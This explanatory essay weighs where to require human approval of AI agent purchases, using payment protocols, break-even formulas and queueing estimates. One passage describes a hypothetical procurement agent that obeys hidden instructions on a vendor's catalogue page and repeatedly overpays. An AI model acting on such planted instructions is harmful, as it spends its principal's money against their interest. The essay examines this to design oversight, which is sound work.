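# Where to Set Human Review Thresholds in Automated Agent Commerce

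## How software agents buy and sell, and where people approve

Agent commerce is buying, selling or negotiating by an AI agent on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. The agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can compare products, fill a basket, bargain over terms and pay. A shopper who sends an agent to find running shoes is a principal. So is a coffee shop that lets an agent buy web services and advertising for a launch, an example from Fortune's (2026) description of Mastercard's plans for business customers.

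Online payment systems were built for a person who looks at a page and clicks "buy". When an agent does the buying, a human review threshold determines which purchases still need a person's approval. The threshold can depend on the amount, on a risk score (an automated estimate of the probability that a transaction is manipulated or fraudulent), or on both. Its simplest form is a spending cap, an amount below which the agent may pay without asking. Purchases are reviewed because agents make mistakes and because an outside party, such as a dishonest seller, can distort an agent's information or instructions until it buys something against the principal's interest. Such a purchase is called a manipulated transaction.

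### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. This example comes from *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the public manual for AP2, a standard Google announced in September 2025 for proving what an agent has permission to buy. A person can take part in this purchase at four points.

The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the principal wants, and the principal confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The principal approves only limits at this stage, such as a particular pair of shoes for under $100, because there is no basket yet.

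When the price falls, perhaps days later, the agent fills a basket at the shop, and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to fill the order. This is probably the best moment for a person to review the purchase, because they can see the exact goods, the seller and the total, and can say no before anyone has paid. But waiting for a review also carries a risk, because the price that triggered the purchase may not last.

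Next the agent asks the credential provider (the wallet or bank that holds the card details) for a means of payment. It typically gets a token that stands in for the real card number. The card issuer, the credential provider or the merchant can interrupt the payment at this point with a challenge through 3DS2, the card industry's procedure for confirming online payments. The principal answers the challenge in a banking app or on another trusted page.

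Then the payment goes through and the agent receives receipts. The principal can still read the statement, return the shoes or dispute the charge, but if they reject the purchase now, they can only try to get the money back.

Software can stop the purchase too. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that merchants' fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases, leading to declines or cancellations. Some merchants refuse agents altogether. Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping agent, Muse, almost immediately, and United Airlines announced restrictions in November 2026, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). So a purchase that the principal has approved can still fail, wherever the review threshold is set.

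### Approval, authentication and audit

The four points involve three activities that are easy to confuse. Approval is a person's decision to accept or reject a purchase, or the limits for one. Authentication is proof of identity. A principal gives it with a fingerprint, and an agent can give it by signing its web requests so that a shop can tell whose agent sent them. Audit happens afterwards, when someone compares what the agent did with what the principal allowed.

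Wallets tend to combine the identity check with approval of the purchase. One screen shows the basket, and the principal's face scan both confirms identity and approves the payment. But the scan only establishes who is holding the phone, not whether that person read the basket or noticed that the seller had substituted an older model. A 3DS2 challenge has the same weakness. It is good at stopping a thief with a stolen card, but a principal whose agent has been deceived by a false listing will pass it easily. A wallet could authenticate every purchase correctly and still catch few manipulated ones. The right threshold therefore depends on how well people review purchases before approving them, and a strong identity check is little evidence of that.

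Auditing purchases after payment avoids delaying them. An audit cannot stop the payment it examines, but it can provide evidence for a refund and help the principal see which purchases to watch next time.

### Mandates in AP2

All three activities leave evidence in a mandate, a signed record of what the principal authorized the agent to buy and within what limits. AP2 is the most fully documented attempt to standardize mandates. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, which names AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a starting point for its own specifications on agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

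AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate covers one finished basket.

When the principal is present, the agent drafts two closed mandates and sends them to a screen that displays them and collects the principal's authentication and consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this screen a trusted surface and bars language models from running it, so the principal reads the mandates themselves rather than a model's paraphrase. Both mandates include a hash of the basket that the merchant signed. The hash is a short string computed from the basket's contents, and it changes if anyone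 alters them, so the approval applies only to that basket.

Purchases in the principal's absence work differently, as AP2's *Flow Examples* set out step by step:

1. The principal signs open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. These contain the limits and the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature later.
2. The agent finds a basket that fits, signs closed mandates with its own private key, and ties them to the open ones.
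3. The credential provider compares the payment with the principal's payment limits and, if it fits, issues a token.
4. The merchant compares the basket with the checkout limits and then starts the charge.

Deterministic code makes the comparison, so an agent that tries to pay $140 under a $100 limit gets an error, however persuasive the seller was. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In the manual's sample, the open mandate names one pair of limited-edition sneakers and one shop, and it expires an hour after signing. An agent may present an open mandate again only after receiving a rejection of its last attempt, because otherwise one permission could pay for several baskets.

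An AP2 mandate can record payment limits in more detail than checkout limits. For payment, AP2 lists an amount range, a total budget for repeated payments, permitted payees and payment instruments, and a range of dates. For checkout, it defines only two limits, the permitted merchants and the permitted items, which it recognizes by their identifiers. This works for shoes but is harder for the manual's other example, an order for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 limit is easy to record, but "near the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable seats or a new type of limit, which AP2 allows developers to define. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, makes a similar complaint about agent permissions in general, and wants mandates to record the trade-offs a principal accepts and the conditions for coming back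 to ask, such as a rule against nonrefundable bookings without consent. Even a perfectly detailed mandate does not show whether someone misled the agent within its limits.

AP2 has a way to call an absent principal back. The merchant or the credential provider can return an error for an unresolved limit, and the purchase then becomes an ordinary one in which the principal approves the finished basket. The manual gives one case for using the error, when a merchant is unsure whether it can meet the request, for instance because the request names no specific product. It sets no amount or level of risk at which anyone should use the error, which leaves the threshold for human review to whoever deploys AP2.

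### Approval settings in late 2026

Most consumer wallets set the human review threshold at zero. OpenAI's first attempt at agent payments, Instant Checkout, let people buy from selected merchants inside a ChatGPT conversation. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that it struggled. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which works on open standards for agents, OpenAI narrowed the effort to product discovery in March 2026 and gave merchants more room to run their own checkouts.

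OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase and limits the first release to US subscribers of the Pro plan, who use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The approval steps are the same whatever the purchase amount. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the principal reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method. The card network issues a token only after this approval, and each approval leaves a record of what the principal allowed.

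In a passage that Steele quotes, OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases entirely, with advance approval bounded by "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". People would then set limits beforehand instead of approving each finished basket as they do now, much as they would with AP2's open mandates.

Stripe made the same initial choice when it opened Link, its consumer wallet, to agents in April 2026. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes the process. An agent asks to spend, the principal reviews the request on the web or in an app, and the agent receives a one-time card or a limited token without seeing the real card details. Stripe gives the example of an agent that watches for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays the deposit. The principal would still have to approve that payment before somebody else took the table. The launch post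 left room for a looser rule later. sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026) quotes it as saying that "today, each request requires the person's review". Meta's Muse began paying through Link later that year, and Stripe says consumers must still approve the total for every purchase.

*The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025), by the card network Visa, describes four successive stages. In "AI Recommends", the agent only advises. In "AI Initiates", it starts a checkout and the principal confirms each payment. In "AI Transacts", it completes low-risk purchases alone within narrow limits, and in "AI Orchestrates", it manages complex purchasing with minimal human input. ChatGPT Wallet and Link are both in the second stage. This is consistent with Visa's statement to Fortune in June 2026 that it expected most agent transactions to send the consumer a notification to approve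 at first.

Visa expects agents to earn more autonomy by proving reliable in lower-risk cases. That seems sensible for honest mistakes, but a good record in those cases is weaker evidence that an agent can resist manipulation, because someone who wants to cheat it has good reason to ignore small purchases and wait until large ones go through without review.

### Payments too small and fast to approve

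Some agent purchases have skipped the second stage. Agents working on a task often need data, computing or another program's services, and may need them thousands of times. In a demonstration recorded in Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, the engineer Steve Kaliski requested weather data for a ZIP code from a server that sells it. The server answered with 402, the web's code for "payment required", along with a price of one cent and an address to pay. Kaliski's software repeated the request with the payment attached, and the server returned the data. The payment was made on a test network, but the design, which Stripe and the company Tempo call the Machine Payments Protocol, is meant for real use. Coinbase's x402 works on the same principle, and AAIF notes that it suits services that cost fractions of a cent.

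Nobody could sensibly approve these payments one at a time. If a person's time is worth $36 an hour, even a one-second glance costs a cent, as much as the weather data itself. A person can still set limits in advance for software to enforce. Stripe's Shared Payment Token, for example, fixes the seller, the currency, a maximum amount and an expiry date. In another part of the same session, Kaliski issued a token with a $25 limit. A $25 charge succeeded, and Stripe declined a $50 one. It therefore makes sense to approve machine payments by setting a budget for the whole task, because a bad one-cent purchase does little harm unless the agent repeats it thousands of times.

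### Why the threshold is an economic choice

Some people advocate human approval of every purchase and others of none, and each side is right about some purchases. Wagman argues that approval of every purchase should not last, since an agent that needs it is just "a faster checkout button". But a principal who skips review risks losing money on manipulated purchases that a person would have stopped, though refunds and disputes may recover some of it. Review takes time and attention, and it loses some good deals because they lapse while the agent waits or the reviewer wrongly refuses them. For a one-cent data request, the burden of review is plainly greater than the risk of skipping it. For a $5,000 holiday with nonrefundable flights, the risk is very likely greater, though that also depends on who has to pay when an agent errs. Most purchases fall between these two, and for them the principal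 has to estimate and compare the burden and the risk, because a general preference for caution or convenience does not settle much.

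## When reviewing a purchase costs less than letting it through

Reviewing a purchase is worthwhile for a principal when the purchase is worth more on average if the agent waits for a person than if the agent completes it alone. Both averages depend on the purchase amount, so comparing them also gives the amount at which review becomes worthwhile, if there is one.

### The break-even rule

Let V be the amount of the purchase, and start with an agent that pays without asking. With probability p, the manipulation rate, the purchase is manipulated and the principal loses r·V, where r, the unrecovered share, is the part of a manipulated payment that refunds and disputes do not return. Otherwise the purchase is good and the principal gains m·V. The margin m is what a good purchase is worth beyond its price, as a share of that price. Someone who would have paid $110 for shoes that cost $100 has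 a margin of 10%. On average, the unreviewed purchase is worth

(1 − p)·m·V − p·r·V

Now suppose a person has to approve it. The review costs c, whatever the reviewer decides. If the purchase is manipulated, the reviewer stops it with probability d, the catch rate, so the principal bears the loss only in the remaining 1 − d of cases. Review also affects good purchases. A share q of them, the deal-loss rate, lapses during the wait, and the reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of the rest. The chance that review destroys a good deal is therefore

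k = q + (1 − q)·f

The factor (1 − q) is there because nobody can refuse a deal that has already lapsed. On average, the reviewed purchase is worth

(1 − p)·(1 − k)·m·V − p·(1 − d)·r·V − c

Subtracting the unreviewed value from the reviewed one cancels most of the terms. Review pays when

p·d·r·V > c + (1 − p)·m·k·V

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average gain on the good deals that fall through because of it. When a good deal falls through, the principal loses only that gain, not the purchase amount, because the money stays in their account.

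Solving for V gives the break-even amount:

V* = c / (p·d·r − (1 − p)·m·k)

The denominator is what review earns on each dollar of the purchase, before the cost of the reviewer's time. If it is positive, review will cover that cost on a large enough purchase. If it is zero, the losses review prevents equal the value of the deals it destroys, so the principal is c worse off at every amount. If it is negative, review loses more money the larger the purchase is. No amount then justifies review, and the negative V* that the formula gives has no meaning as a threshold.

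The derivation assumes that a manipulator's offer does not lapse while the agent waits. This is plausible for a forged listing, which the forger can leave up indefinitely, but less so for a scam that depends on rushing the buyer. In that case, the delay itself would stop some bad purchases, so review would be worth slightly more.

### A running example

The figures below are illustrative. At the $36 an hour used earlier for a person's time, a $2 review lasts three minutes and twenty seconds.

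| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation rate | p | 1% |
| Catch rate | d | 60% |
| Unrecovered share | r | 80% |
| Margin | m | 10% |
| Deal-loss rate | q | 2% |
| Wrong-rejection rate | f | 2% |
| Review cost | c | $2 |

If the agent asks more than once about the same purchase, c should include the cost of every request. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates oversight costs this way, multiplying the expected number of visits to each decision point by the extra cost of sending the decision to a person.

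With these figures, review has a probability k = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.96%, of destroying a good deal. On a $1,000 purchase, it prevents an average loss of $4.80 and destroys an average gain of $3.92. The net benefit of 88 cents is less than the $2 cost of review, so the principal should let the purchase through. On a $5,000 purchase, the net benefit is $4.40, which is more than review costs. The break-even amount is about $2,270.

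Two changes to the inputs show how sensitive that amount is.

| Case | Loss prevented per $1,000 | Gain destroyed per $1,000 | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $4.80 | $3.92 | about $2,270 |
| p rises to 3% | $14.40 | $3.84 | about $190 |
| q rises to 10% | $4.80 | $11.68 | none |

Tripling the manipulation rate triples the prevented loss but barely changes the destroyed gain, because 97% of purchases are still good. The amount left to pay the reviewer grows twelvefold, from 88 cents to $10.56 per $1,000, so the break-even amount falls to one-twelfth of its previous level.

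When the deal-loss rate q rises to 10%, review catches as many manipulated purchases as before but loses nearly 12% of the good ones. Those lost deals cost the principal more than review saves, and the net loss grows with the purchase amount. With the other figures unchanged, review is not worth its cost at any purchase amount once q reaches about 2.9%. Since q depends partly on how long requests wait in a queue, a slow reviewer could push it past that level even if the purchases themselves stay the same.

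Similarly, if the manipulation rate p is below about 0.82%, no purchase in this example is large enough to justify review. A principal who thinks p is "around 1%" is close to that limit and should probably treat $2,270 as a rough figure.

Underestimating p can cost more than overestimating it. For the same $1,000 purchase, a principal who believes p is 1% when it is really 3% skips a review that was worth $8.56 on average. One who believes p is 3% when it is really 1% pays for a review that loses $1.12. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model of people checking AI-written drafts. When a draft is error-prone enough, a checker who underestimates its error rate by a factor of ten loses 6.7 times the average time needed to find an error, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses 1.4 times that average.

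Lijo's model also treats the length of a check as a choice, with each extra minute finding fewer errors than the one before. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, but 600 to fix if it gets through, any check takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the more likely a draft is to contain an error, the longer the check should be. The same is surely true of purchases. A longer review raises both d and c, so the principal should estimate them together for a review of a stated length.

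Lijo then tested some of this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When the reviewer's estimate of the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model and no people, but it illustrates a risk with approval screens. Telling reviewers that manipulation is rare may lower d along with their estimate of p.

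### Why good deals belong in the calculation

Destroyed deals belong in the formula, though they are easy to leave out because nobody sees them on a statement. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) defines the total cost of a fraud detector as the amounts of the frauds it misses plus the administrative cost. Using that definition in the running example would drop the destroyed deals, reduce the formula to c / (p·d·r), and lower the threshold to about $417. The principal would then review every purchase between $417 and $2,270 at a loss.

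A fraud system now running at Amazon uses a rule much closer to the one above. The rule, which Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe in *FraudFox*, compares the expected profit from passing an order with the expected profit from investigating it. It includes the cost of the investigation, the seller's margin, the loss from a missed fraud, and a "friction" cost for annoying an honest customer. They reject the more obvious approach of multiplying an order's price by its probability of fraud and investigating whenever the result is high, because it would send nearly every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers.

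With a 10% margin, a loss of 90% of the price on each missed fraud, a $2 investigation and no friction cost, Butler and colleagues' formula investigates a $20 order if its probability of fraud reaches 20%, and a $500 order if it reaches 10.4%. The threshold falls as the price rises, but never below 10%. The threshold in the running example is much lower, at 0.82%, mainly because their formula assumes an investigated honest order earns nothing, which amounts to setting k at 100%. That may overstate the cost of investigation, since many honest customers will wait a day for their order. The derivation also reduces Amazon's actual choices to two, pass or investigate.

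Medicine developed the same kind of threshold much earlier. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold approach to clinical decisions and defined a "test threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should rule the disease out without testing. Below that probability, testing does more harm by sending healthy people for treatment than good by finding the sick. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give the formula in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, and it produces the 0.82% limit if the catch rate replaces the test's sensitivity and k replaces its rate of false alarms. They add that a test with a real cost, or one that can injure the patient, may be a bad idea even when the probability is slightly above the threshold. Similarly, reviewing a purchase with a p just over 0.82% is worth its cost only if the amount is very large.

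Most physicians in the studies the review covers said they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations from the expected harms and benefits put the threshold at 2% to 3%. One explanation that de Rooij and colleagues discuss is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. Principals might have a similar bias, perhaps feeling worse about approving a fraud than about losing a bargain. If so, it would be better to calculate the threshold than to ask them what feels right.

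### When one error leads to many

An agent's errors are often connected, but the break-even rule treats errors in different purchases as independent. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical procurement agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order without approval. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and buys from that vendor forty times at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

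Suppose an error in the running example would also repeat forty times, and catching the first bad purchase would lead the principal to stop the rest. Reviewing the first purchase would then prevent forty losses for the cost of one review, and its break-even amount would fall from $2,270 to about $11. Most manipulations will not repeat so reliably, but this extreme case suggests that the first purchase from an unfamiliar seller deserves more attention than its amount alone would justify.

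Darapaneni and colleagues put this spreading of errors into a simple model. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than a does because each error has more unreviewed actions to spread through. To find the cheapest a, take the derivative and set it to zero:

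−c + h + 2·β·h·a = 0

a = (c − h) / (2·h·β)

If β is zero, this formula does not apply, because the cost is a straight line in a and the cheapest point is at one end. The principal should review everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is smaller. Manufacturers have long known this as quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells Deming's example of a television maker that spent 30 cents testing each incoming circuit. Fixing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, and with 60 circuits in each set the company was wasting $17.76 per television. Deming's rule requires a stable defect rate, so even a company that inspects nothing must sample occasionally to check that the rate has not changed.

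With β above zero, reviewing some actions and letting the rest through can be cheapest. Darapaneni and colleagues plot three cases with β = 1.5. In the first, they describe the agent's harm per action as a third of the review cost and put the optimal unreviewed share at 0.78, but that number fits a ratio of 0.3. At exactly one third the optimum is 0.67, so the principal should review a third of the actions instead of a little over a fifth. When h is 0.8 of c, the optimum drops to 0.08, and when h exceeds c the principal should review everything. The paper also concludes that the principal should allow some autonomy, but not full autonomy, whenever h is below c. This is slightly too strong, because with β = 1.5 the formula gives 1 or more once h falls to a quarter of c, and leaving every action unreviewed is then cheapest.

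T(a) leaves out missed manipulations and destroyed deals, but with a small adjustment it can use figures from the running example. For a batch of $1,000 purchases, each review costs $5.92 ($2 for the reviewer and $3.92 for good deals destroyed) and could prevent $4.80 of harm. If errors do not spread, the principal should review none of these purchases, as the break-even rule already implied. If β is more than about 0.12, some are worth reviewing. At β = 1.5, the best share to review is 92%, which costs about $5.90 per purchase, compared with $12 for reviewing none.

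So a modest amount of spreading can reverse the answer for mid-sized purchases. Unfortunately, nobody knows what β is for a real agent. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated the model's parameters in any setting, and they present their figures only to illustrate its shape.

Review can also fail when the same flawed evidence misleads both the agents and the reviewer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each agent has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 10%, all nine rely on the same flawed evidence, and each has an 80% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases. Sending every case to a verifier raises the error rate slightly, to 11.80%, if the verifier is 98% accurate in normal cases but always wrong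 when the shared evidence is flawed.

A person who approves a purchase after reading the same forged product page that fooled the agent may be a verifier of this kind. The catch rate d in the break-even rule therefore has to be measured on manipulated purchases, because a reviewer who is excellent at catching ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong shoe size, could still miss many manipulations. Agreement among several agents is also not a good reason to assume a lower p. In Krishnamaneni's model, when agents are wrong 90% of the time on flawed evidence, 24% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

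### Losses the principal cannot absorb

The break-even rule is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1,600 the same as a certain loss of $16. This is reasonable for a large firm that makes thousands of purchases, because its actual losses will be close to the average. It is less reasonable for someone whose savings are not much larger than the purchase.

*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) illustrates the difference with an example Daniel Bernoulli used in 1738. A merchant with $100,000 sends out a ship. If it arrives, the merchant earns $4,000, but there is a 5% chance of losing the ship, which would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. The expected payout is $1,700, so a risk-neutral merchant would refuse.

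Peters and Adamou argue that the merchant should look at how fast wealth grows over many voyages. Losses compound, so a merchant who loses 30% needs a gain of 43% to recover. On this measure the uninsured merchant's wealth grows by about 1.9% a month and the insured merchant's by about 2.2%, so the policy is worth its price. This is equivalent to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. Bernoulli had proposed that for a different reason, which was that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists still argue about which reason is right, but a principal who accepts either can use the same arithmetic.

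Review resembles insurance in that the principal pays a small, regular cost to avoid a rare, large loss. Suppose the principal in the running example has $2,500 and the agent wants to spend $2,000. That is below the risk-neutral break-even amount of $2,270, so review would lose 24 cents on average. But an unrecovered loss of $1,600 would take 64% of this principal's money, and on the logarithmic scale it counts for about 1.6 times its dollar amount. With that adjustment, review is worth roughly $6 more than it costs, and the break-even amount falls to about $1,000. For a principal with $100,000, the break-even amount would be about $2,160, so the adjustment makes little difference.

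Review does not solve the problem of a loss that would ruin the principal. Suppose losing the money from one manipulated purchase would bankrupt a small firm. If review catches 60% of manipulated purchases, it lowers the chance of bankruptcy from 1% to 0.4% per purchase. Over a hundred such purchases, the chance of bankruptcy would be about 63% without review and 33% with it. On the logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so no margin could compensate for either risk.

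A firm in this position should first make the loss survivable by paying through escrow, insuring the purchase, choosing a refundable booking or splitting the order. It should forbid the agent to make any payment that the firm cannot protect in one of these ways. The break-even rule is useful only for the purchases that remain. Insurers reason about their own solvency in much the same way. Peters and Adamou note that actuaries in practice focus on limiting the chance of insolvency and make little use of utility functions.

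The limit has to apply to the total the agent could lose before a person next checks its purchases, as well as to each payment. Forty bad orders of 50,000 rupees each would add up to two million rupees, which might ruin a firm that could easily absorb one such loss.

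## Estimating the deals lost while approval is pending

In the running example, review becomes unprofitable at every purchase amount if the deal-loss rate q rises from 2% to about 2.9%, so a principal needs a fairly precise estimate of q.

### How waiting loses a deal

Some offers expire at a fixed time. If a ticket site holds seats for ten minutes, a review that takes longer loses them. Other stock can sell out at any moment, and a seller who is bargaining with several buyers may take the first one to commit. Prices move while the agent waits, sometimes past the principal's limit. Purchases also fail when people miss the notification or give up on the approval screen.

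A lapse sometimes loses only part of the gain. Suppose shoes worth $110 to the principal rise from $100 to $102 during the wait. The principal still buys them and loses $2 of a $10 gain, so the purchase should count as a fifth of a lapse. The same applies if the offer disappears but the agent can find the shoes elsewhere for $102. If the price falls during the wait, the principal should subtract the saving from the total.

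It makes sense to estimate q separately for each kind of purchase, because some purchases can wait much longer than others. An agent that reorders printer paper can probably wait until morning, but one that buys concert tickets cannot. Tolerance for delay also varied among the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), most of which were productivity tools. Teams most often set the maximum acceptable delay in minutes, 17% had set no limit, and some ran requests in overnight batches.

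### Estimating the rate from timestamps

The simplest method needs the time when the agent asked, the time when the person decided and, if the offer lapsed, the time when it did. The principal divides the number of lapses by the total time that good offers spent waiting. If 600 offers waited 100 hours altogether and 20 lapsed, the lapse rate θ is 0.2 per hour. If that rate is constant, the chance that an offer lapses during a wait of t hours is

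1 − e^(−θt)

which is about 2% for six minutes and 18% for an hour.

The time of the lapse is often missing because an agent that checks the offer only after approval learns that it lapsed, but not when. *Self-reporting and screening* (2018) deals with the same gap in records of patients who leave a queue without telling anyone, so that staff notice only when they call them. Treating the moment of discovery as the moment of the lapse makes offers seem to last longer than they do, and so understates θ. The agent can avoid this by checking the offer every minute. For older records, the principal can assign each surviving offer the probability e^(−θw) and each lapsed one 1 − e^(−θw), where w is its wait, and choose the θ that makes the records as a whole most likely.

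The lapse rate may not be constant, though. At the call centre in *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018), callers became less likely to hang up as the first minute passed, but more likely when a recording told them that their call was important. A ticket basket, by contrast, is held until its deadline and then released. Grouping lapses by length of wait will show whether one rate fits.

Only the waits of reviewed purchases matter for q, so the average delay across all transactions is a poor guide. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models a system in which software settles some cases quickly and the rest wait for a person, so resolution times form two clusters. If every purchase takes a minute and 10% wait a further hour for review, the average is seven minutes, but each purchase takes either one minute or 61.

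### Adding delays at random

Estimates based on timestamps can be wrong when the same event lengthens the wait and makes the offer lapse. On a big sale day, requests pile up and stock sells out faster, so long waits look more harmful than they would be in an ordinary week. If a reviewer handles urgent requests first, long waits look less harmful than they are, because the offers most likely to lapse get the shortest waits.

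Random delays remove this problem. Of the purchases that the agent would normally complete alone, the principal holds a small random share for, say, 5, 20 or 60 minutes and lets the rest go through at once. The effect of the delay is the difference in completion rate between the delayed and immediate purchases. The comparison is necessary because some purchases fail without any delay, for instance when a merchant blocks agents. *Microsoft SCA Testing Results*, by Jordaan, describes a similar design for identity checks, in which Microsoft has sent a small random percentage of its European customers' purchases for authentication since September 2019.

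At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, such a test needs about 375 purchases in each group to distinguish a 6% loss from a 2% loss, and about 3,800 to distinguish 3% from 2%, as the running example requires. A wallet provider could easily run the larger test and publish the result, but a household does not make enough purchases.

### One reviewer and a growing queue

A principal can also predict q from the reviewer's workload. Suppose one reviewer handles 30 cases an hour on average and offers lapse at 0.2 per hour, which are again illustrative figures. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around their average of two minutes. If λ requests arrive each hour, the time from request to decision follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(30 − λ) hours. Each offer is then in a race between a decision,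 which comes at a rate of 30 − λ per hour, and a lapse, which comes at 0.2. The chance that the lapse comes first is its share of the combined rate:

q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 30 − λ)

The table applies this to $5,000 purchases, with the running example's figures for everything else.

| Requests per hour | Mean wait | q | Net value of each review | Net value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 1.3% | $5.72 | $86 |
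| 20 | 6 minutes | 2.0% | $2.59 | $52 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 6.3% | −$18.22 | −$492 |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 16.7% | −$68.75 | −$1,994 |

At 20 requests an hour, q is the same as in the running example and reviewing a $5,000 purchase is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile at about 22 requests an hour, when the reviewer is still idle about a quarter of the time. At 27 requests an hour, each review prevents an average loss of $24 but loses an average gain of about $40, even though p is still 1% and the reviewer is just as good. The net loss would be greater for a larger purchase.

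Reviewing more purchases makes each review less valuable, because every request lengthens the wait for those behind it. At 20 requests an hour, one more request per hour adds about 0.06 lost deals an hour. Only a third of that loss falls on the extra request, and the rest falls on the requests it delays. A principal who applies the break-even rule to one purchase at a time, using the current q, will miss the other two-thirds and send too many purchases to review. For $5,000 purchases, the most profitable load is about 15 requests an hour, half the reviewer's capacity, provided the reviewer has other work in between.

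Hiring a second reviewer to take half of the 27 requests also helps, cutting the mean wait to under four minutes and q to 1.2%. Even if the cost of each review rises to $2.67, enough to pay both reviewers $36 for every hour, review still gains about $150 an hour.

The formula assumes that lapsed requests stay in the queue and waste the reviewer's time. If they leave, the requests behind them wait less and fewer of those offers lapse. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) identifies this feedback as a reason why exact results for such queues are rare. In this example, withdrawing each request the moment its offer lapses would cut q from 6.3% to about 4% at 27 requests an hour, and from 17% to about 5% at 29. A wallet could easily make this change, but 4% is still too high for review to be worthwhile here.

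### Approval delays in a working trading agent

Approvals also wait while reviewers sleep or are away for the weekend. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows live market prices but risks no real money. Each night the agent reviews its day and can propose changes to its own trading strategies. For the first two and a half weeks, each of these changes needed the operator's approval. The six proposals took a median of 8.8 hours to resolve and ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. Over the next five weeks, software checked and applied 56 such proposals, each within about two minutes.

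Most of those 8.8 hours were probably time away from the screen. The queue formula leaves out that time, so a principal with a day job should rely on recorded waits. At a lapse rate of 0.2 per hour, an offer would have an 83% chance of lapsing within 8.8 hours and less than a 1% chance within two minutes. Changes to a trading strategy do not lapse like that, and Zhang considers a next-morning decision acceptable for them.

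Twelve stock orders also waited for approval during the study, and the operator approved eleven. According to a note in the agent's memory, approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes for volatile stocks, and some orders went through on the wrong side of their triggers. Under one rule, Micron shares were to be sold above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038. Under another, shares were to be bought below $1,030, but the purchase price was $1,034. The lag is the agent's own estimate, not a figure from the system's ledger, but the price differences give some idea of the cost. With the running example's 10% margin, a price 1.1% worse, as in the Micron sale, reduces the gain by about a ninth.

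The operator had more to undo when approving nothing in advance. The agent added 19 rules on its own during the five weeks, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after they took effect. Some of the removed rules may not have been bad, since the operator may have reorganized a strategy for other reasons. The study also covers only one operator, who is one of its authors, and two periods with different market conditions. A person with real money at stake might well respond faster.

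### When people abandon the approval step

A reviewer who responds promptly can still lose a deal by abandoning the approval partway through. There is little evidence on agent purchases, but card payments are a useful comparison because 3DS challenges often interrupt a purchase to ask for a code or a fingerprint.

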